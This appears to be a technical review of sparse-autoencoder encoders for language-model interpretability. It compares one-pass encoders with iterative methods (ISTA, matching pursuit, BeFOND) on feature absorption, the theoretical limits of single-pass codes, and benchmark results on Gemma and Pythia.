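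In the final runs, a good TopK SAE had a latent matching each of the 22 features with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of those latents never activated for their feature. A deliberately poor SAE had such matches for 18 features, and three of those latents never activated for theirs. In an earlier run of the poor SAE, the paper reports that 77% of the best-matching latents (17 of 22) were silent for their feature, but this includes matches below 0.9. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above that threshold.

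In all five cases in the final runs, the toy model had given two features opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. The absolute cosine counts this latent as a match for both features, but because of the ReLU, it responds to only one of them. This would happen even if the encoder row and the decoder column were exactly parallel, so the encoder's direction is not needed to explain these cases. Checking the sign of the cosine is enough to find them.

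Bal describes a second cause, in which the latent has the right sign but its value is not among the k largest. This affected one borderline case in the poor SAE, which counted as a match on one computer system but not on another. A turned encoder row could keep a latent out of the top k, but so could a short row, a low bias or larger values in other latents.

Bal also used 83 concepts, each defined by a few example prompts, to test a released SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts matched a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never activated. This shows that the problem can occur in a real SAE, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often.

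### How to tell the causes apart

One participant in the discussion of absorption suggested comparing the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder row with those that score highest along its decoder column. Differences between the two lists would point to absorption. But cancelled interference produces the same differences, as the two examples show:

| | Overlapping features | Absorbed feature |
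|---|---|---|
| input | feature 1 alone | a dog |
| latent examined | latent 2 | animal |
| dot product with decoder column | 0.6 | 1 |
| dot product with encoder row | 0 | 0 |
| is the latent's feature present? | no | yes |

Only the last row of the table distinguishes them, and it requires labels, which the first-letter task provides for one family of features. A test would take all tokens that start with S, find those on which the S latent is inactive, and check whether another active latent has a decoder column that contains the S direction. If so, the turned encoder row is preventing the latent from firing on a feature that is present. If the latent is inactive only on tokens that start with other letters, the row is correctly keeping it off when the feature is absent.

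Without labels, cross-gains are more informative when weighted by how often and how strongly two latents are active together. Cancelled interference should produce overlapping decoder columns and small cross-gains for latents that are often active together, whereas complete absorption produces the same pattern for latents that are never active together. The method will misjudge partial absorption and cannot distinguish an absorbed feature from an absent one, so it can only supplement labelled tests.

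Averages of the encoder-decoder cosine should exclude latents that are almost never active. Subtracting the component that all encoder rows share would show how much of the remaining angle comes from the hidden bias. Rescaling an activation vector without changing its direction would show which latents switch on or off because of length alone.

The most direct experiment would train tied and untied SAEs from the same starting weights, on the same data, with the same number of active latents and an encoder bias in both. It would then measure reconstruction error and the missed and false activations on labelled inputs. If untying mainly reduces false activations, the encoder is cancelling interference. If reconstruction improves but general latents more often fail to activate when their features are present, at least part of the improvement comes from absorption.

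## What would further steps add?

The first ISTA step starts from a code of zero, so it cannot explain anything away. The second step can, because it compares the decoder columns with x − Dz, the part of x that the first code does not reconstruct. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to seeing a wet lawn and a wet roof. The wet roof suggests rain, which would also explain the wet lawn, so a sprinkler becomes less likely.

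### A different encoder for each set of active latents

Before the threshold, the second step gives latent i the value

v_i = ηd_iᵀx + (1 − η)z_i − η Σ d_iᵀd_j z_j,

where z is the code from the first step and the sum runs over the other latents. The last term removes interference, and it is large only if overlapping latents are active on this particular input. A fixed encoder, even with turned rows, cancels interference only on average.

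Inserting the formula for the first code shows what changes. Let A be the set of latents active after the first step. For a latent i outside A, the second step takes the dot product of x with

η(d_i − η Σ (d_iᵀd_j) d_j), summed over the latents j in A,

and adds a constant. This row is the decoder column minus part of its overlap with each active column. Two ISTA steps therefore act like one pass through an encoder whose rows depend on which latents are active. If the active set stays the same in later steps and its columns are linearly independent, the rows for the active latents approach the dual basis of those columns, which no fixed encoder can do for every active set.

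Suppose the directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), and latent 2 should stay inactive when feature 1 or feature 3 appears alone, however strong it is. A single encoder row can guarantee this only if neither cross-gain is positive. A row with a self-gain of 1 has the form d₂ + t(0.8, −0.6), and its cross-gains with features 1 and 3 are 0.6 + 0.8t and 0.28 − 0.96t. The first is nonpositive only when t is at most −0.75, and the second only when t is at least about 0.29, so no row meets both conditions. ISTA with λ = 0.1 ends with latent 2 at zero in both cases, at every strength.

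Latent 2 may take several steps to reach zero. With η = ½ and a feature of strength 1, it reaches zero at step 10 if feature 1 is present and at step 4 if feature 3 is. When feature 1 is present, the second step lowers latent 2 only from 0.25 to 0.24.

### Two limits on a single pass

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder consisting of a linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. They assume that n is at least about k log(m/k) and that D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Under these conditions x determines the code, so any failure is due to the encoder.

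The reason is a shortage of dimensions. The vector Wx has m entries, but it can only vary in n dimensions, and a function applied to each entry separately cannot supply the rest. A short argument makes this precise. Suppose that latent i outputs f_i(w_iᵀx) and that this is always the correct strength. When features i and j are present with strengths s and t, the latent's input is

w_iᵀx = (w_iᵀd_i)s + (w_iᵀd_j)t.

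If the cross-gain w_iᵀd_j were not zero, two pairs of strengths with different values of s would give the same sum, and f_i cannot return two values for one input. Every cross-gain must therefore be zero. Every self-gain must be nonzero, because otherwise the latent would not respond to its own feature. WD would then be a diagonal matrix of rank m, but its rank is at most n.

The argument applies only when two features are active together. If only one feature is active at a time, negative cross-gains cause no error, which is why the three directions at 120 degrees gave exact codes for single features.

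Vafaii and colleagues proved a second limit, on probabilities instead of strengths. In their model, each feature is present or absent independently of the others, and x contains Gaussian noise. If column d_i is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other column, no combination of encoder row, bias and scalar function can give, for every x, the exact probability that feature i is present. This applies to every latent in a generic overcomplete dictionary.

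The proof looks at the direction in which x has to change to raise that probability fastest. For a function of a single dot product w_iᵀx, this direction is always parallel to w_i. For the true probability it varies. With two features, feature 1 becomes more probable fastest along

d₁ − c(x)d₂,

where c(x) is the probability that feature 2 is present if feature 1 is absent, minus the probability that it is present if feature 1 is present too. Take an overlap of 0.6, features that are each present half the time, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. At x = d₁, the main rival explanation is that feature 2 is present alone. There c is 0.92, and the evidence lies close to the direction d₁ − d₂. At x = d₁ + d₂, feature 2 is almost certainly present whether or not feature 1 is, so c is practically zero and the evidence lies along d₁. No single row can point in both directions.

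The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, gated SAEs with shared weights, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that use a fixed threshold after training. It doesn't cover TopK, because a latent is active only if its dot product is among the k largest, so its output depends on more than one projection. When TopK keeps latents i and j, it outputs their dot products, which give the right strengths only if the cross-gains are zero. The rank argument therefore rules out exact TopK codes too, although TopK may still choose the right latents.

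Neither theorem gives the size of the error, which could be negligible on nearly all real inputs. Results on the synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench give a rough idea. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) reports that the best SAE first tested on it detected features with an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false responses. A logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 0.97. Logistic regression is also one projection followed by a scalar function, so both limits apply to it. The one-pass form therefore accounts for at most 0.03 of the SAE's 0.12 shortfall on this benchmark, and most of the shortfall has another source, such as having to learn without labels.

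### More steps on a trained dictionary

The easiest way to add steps is to keep a trained SAE's decoder and compute the codes by iteration. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this on synthetic data with known features, holding back certain combinations of features during training. They computed codes for the same test inputs in three ways:

- a single pass through the SAE's encoder
- FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, starting from zero
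- FISTA on the same dictionary, starting from the encoder's output

Neither version of FISTA recovered the features meaningfully better than the encoder did, because the SAE's decoder columns pointed in substantially wrong directions, which better codes cannot correct. With the true dictionary and up to 10,000 features, FISTA's codes correlated with the true codes at 0.95 or higher on familiar combinations and 0.83 or higher on new ones.

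However, in the abstract for the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues wrote the opposite, that computing codes separately for each input substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In the full text, which was corrected after publication, they describe the comparison and conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The full text is therefore the better guide, but the result needs replicating.

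In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) blame the shared encoder for several known faults of SAEs, including absorption and dead latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with semi-amortized ones, which refine the encoder's code for each input, and with non-amortized ones, which don't use an encoder. They report that relying less on the encoder significantly reduced various faults.

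Vafaii and colleagues read the detailed results as mixed. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed how well their latents detected labelled concepts. Removing the encoder produced more dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia, and on Gemma it made TopK SAEs split concepts across latents more often. But Sun and colleagues found that on Pythia-160M, both alternatives made targeted probes more selective and generally worked better for changing the model's output through latents.

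Further steps can improve reconstruction without improving detection because ISTA lowers the objective F, which contains no term for whether a latent is active when its concept is present. If the dictionary has absorbed a feature, further steps can even make detection worse. The earlier absorbing dictionary has an animal column (1, 0) and a dog column (0.71, 0.71). With a tied encoder, the dog input x = (1, 1) gives dot products of 1 and 1.41, so one pass with λ = 0.1 activates both latents. Further ISTA steps converge to the code (0, 1.31). The dog column alone reconstructs x closely enough that the animal latent switches off, even though a dog is an animal.

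### Training with an iterative encoder

If the dictionary is the bottleneck, the extra steps may be more useful during training. Several groups have tried this with matching pursuit, an old greedy algorithm. It picks the decoder column with the largest dot product with the part of the input not yet reconstructed, subtracts the component along that column, and repeats. The first pick is the one a tied TopK encoder with k = 1 would make, and each later pick takes the earlier ones into account.

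Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around this algorithm, partly to capture features that form hierarchies, such as dogs within animals. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, compared this design with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had about 32,000 latents, were trained on the same 300 million tokens, and averaged either 85 or 265 active latents.

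The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better in every comparison, and none of their latents died. But on a collection of over 140 datasets, classifiers that had to recognize a concept from one or 16 of their latents did notably worse. They also showed much more feature absorption, which the design was supposed to reduce. Chanin suggests that the more expressive encoder makes absorption easier. The animal example supports this. With the absorbing dictionary, matching pursuit picks the dog column first, and subtracting it leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the animal latent never activates. The subtraction has the same effect as the turned encoder row in the earlier example, although the weights are tied.

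Each iteration also takes as much compute as a full pass through an ordinary encoder, and the iterations must run one after another. The standard version took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. A version with exactly 85 iterations per input trained more than three times as fast as the standard version and reconstructed slightly better. Chanin trained only a few SAEs and does not consider the comparison rigorous.

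*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) also uses matching pursuit in place of a trained encoder, with a dictionary that needs only about a million tokens. Replacing the activations of Pythia models with its reconstructions worsened the models' predictions about as much as using an SAE's reconstructions, or slightly more. On Gemma-2, it worsened predictions substantially more than an SAE did.

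In Chanin's 2026 experiment, Claude, an AI system, searched for better SAE designs on SynthSAEBench. Without being told to, it found Gregor and LeCun's paper on learned ISTA and adapted the method into an encoder that refines its first code over a few steps, reusing the same encoder matrix. Together with several other changes, this raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the logistic regression, and the average cosine between learned and true directions from 0.78 to 0.84. Using more than three steps, or a separate matrix for each step, improved reconstruction but made the SAE track the true features less well. The results on language models were mixed. A step size of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE, and the effects of smaller step sizes could not be distinguished from noise.

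In the discussion below Chanin's post, another researcher describes a cheaper correction that agents found on the same task. For each active latent, it computes

d_iᵀ(x̄ − Σ d_j z_j), summed over the other active latents,

and switches the latent off if the result is below a threshold. In other words, it checks whether x still contains evidence for the feature once the other latents have accounted for their share. This reached an F1 score of 0.989, above the logistic regression. That is what one would expect if one projection is not quite enough. But in both cases the agents tried many ideas against a single benchmark, so part of the gain may come from fitting that benchmark.

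### An iterative model on Gemma

The strongest results for iteration come from BeFOND, a model that Vafaii and colleagues published in October 2026. Instead of an encoder, it uses repeated updates that raise or lower each latent's probability of being present according to the evidence in x. Latents with positively overlapping columns suppress one another in proportion to their current probabilities, as in ISTA.

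They trained BeFOND and several other SAEs on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and also evaluated the released Gemma Scope SAEs, which had 8 billion tokens of training at the largest size. The disentanglement score comes from RAVEL, a test in which one tries to change a single attribute, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The second score is the accuracy of classifiers that use only one latent. With 524,288 latents, the results were:

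| Model | Attribute disentanglement | One-latent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND, 10 steps | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| best one-pass SAE with the same training data | 0.748 (BatchTopK) | 0.774 (Matryoshka) |
| Gemma Scope | 0.756 | 0.774 |
| mean-field model, 20 steps | 0.685 | 0.751 |

BeFOND's advantage on the first score grew with dictionary size and was large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.004 for BeFOND and BatchTopK. Its advantage on accuracy was small, and the methods were even closer with five latents instead of one.

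The last row makes it hard to attribute BeFOND's results to the steps alone. The mean-field model also computes its codes iteratively, with twice as many steps, yet it did worse than the one-pass SAEs. It learns its dictionary with Adam, the usual optimizer, whereas BeFOND's learning rule rescales the updates so that columns for rare features learn about as fast as those for common ones. To separate the two factors, Vafaii and colleagues removed the suppression between latents in tests on synthetic data. BeFOND then recovered the true directions less well, and the drop grew as the features overlapped more. Explaining away therefore helps in learning the dictionary, at least on synthetic data, but the Gemma results reflect both the iterative steps and the learning rule.

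### Could an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues stopped at one pass partly to save compute, but also because they worried that an iterative method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. To use a feature, the model has to extract it from its own activations. An MLP layer does this much as an SAE encoder does, with dot products, biases and a nonlinearity, and does not solve the exact sparse recovery problem.

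If this is right, one-step errors should also matter less than the theorems suggest. A model that reads its features in one step works better if their directions are arranged so that one step is accurate enough. The features with the worst one-step errors would tend to be ones the model uses little.

However, one encoder pass is only a rough measure of what a network can extract from its activations. A model with dozens of layers can detect one feature in an early layer and use the result to correct its estimate of another later on. Each layer of Bai and Ma's language model has two built-in ISTA steps, so a one-pass encoder would be weaker than the layers it is meant to imitate. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model has no further layer to process the MLP activations, so even a single ReLU pass may be stronger than anything the model does with them.

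The encoder also affects which dictionary the SAE learns. Suppose the SAE has already learned the correct columns from the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). When feature 1 appears alone, a tied encoder with a bias of −0.1 outputs (0.9, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (−0.2, −0.4). With the code held fixed, gradient descent moves each column in the direction of the remainder, in proportion to its latent's output. This turns column 1 away from column 2, although its direction was already correct. ISTA's final code, (0.9, 0), leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0), which doesn't turn column 1 because it is parallel to d₁. Worse codes can therefore produce worse columns, even for features that the model reads easily.

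How much further steps help depends on the data. Arora and colleagues' theorem shows that one-step codes can be good enough to learn a dictionary when overlaps are small and features are nearly independent. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, dictionary learning with FISTA codes recovered 100 features almost perfectly from 1,000 training samples, with a correlation of 0.98. With 5,000 features it failed, and its codes were about as inaccurate as an SAE's. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, classifiers using the FISTA codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, only slightly above the 95.6% for raw activations. Classifiers using a TopK SAE's codes averaged 94.6% and did worse than those using FISTA codes on all eight datasets.

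Interventions test more directly whether the model can use a feature, because changing a feature it cannot use should not change its answers in a specific way. In the RAVEL test, BeFOND's latents changed the intended attribute more successfully than BatchTopK's (0.800 against 0.719) and left other attributes unchanged more often (0.854 against 0.776). The iterative method evidently did not find mainly features that Gemma cannot use. But an intervention adds a feature at a strength the experimenter chooses, so it does not show that Gemma can detect the same feature when it is weak and partly hidden by others, which is when the extra steps make the most difference.
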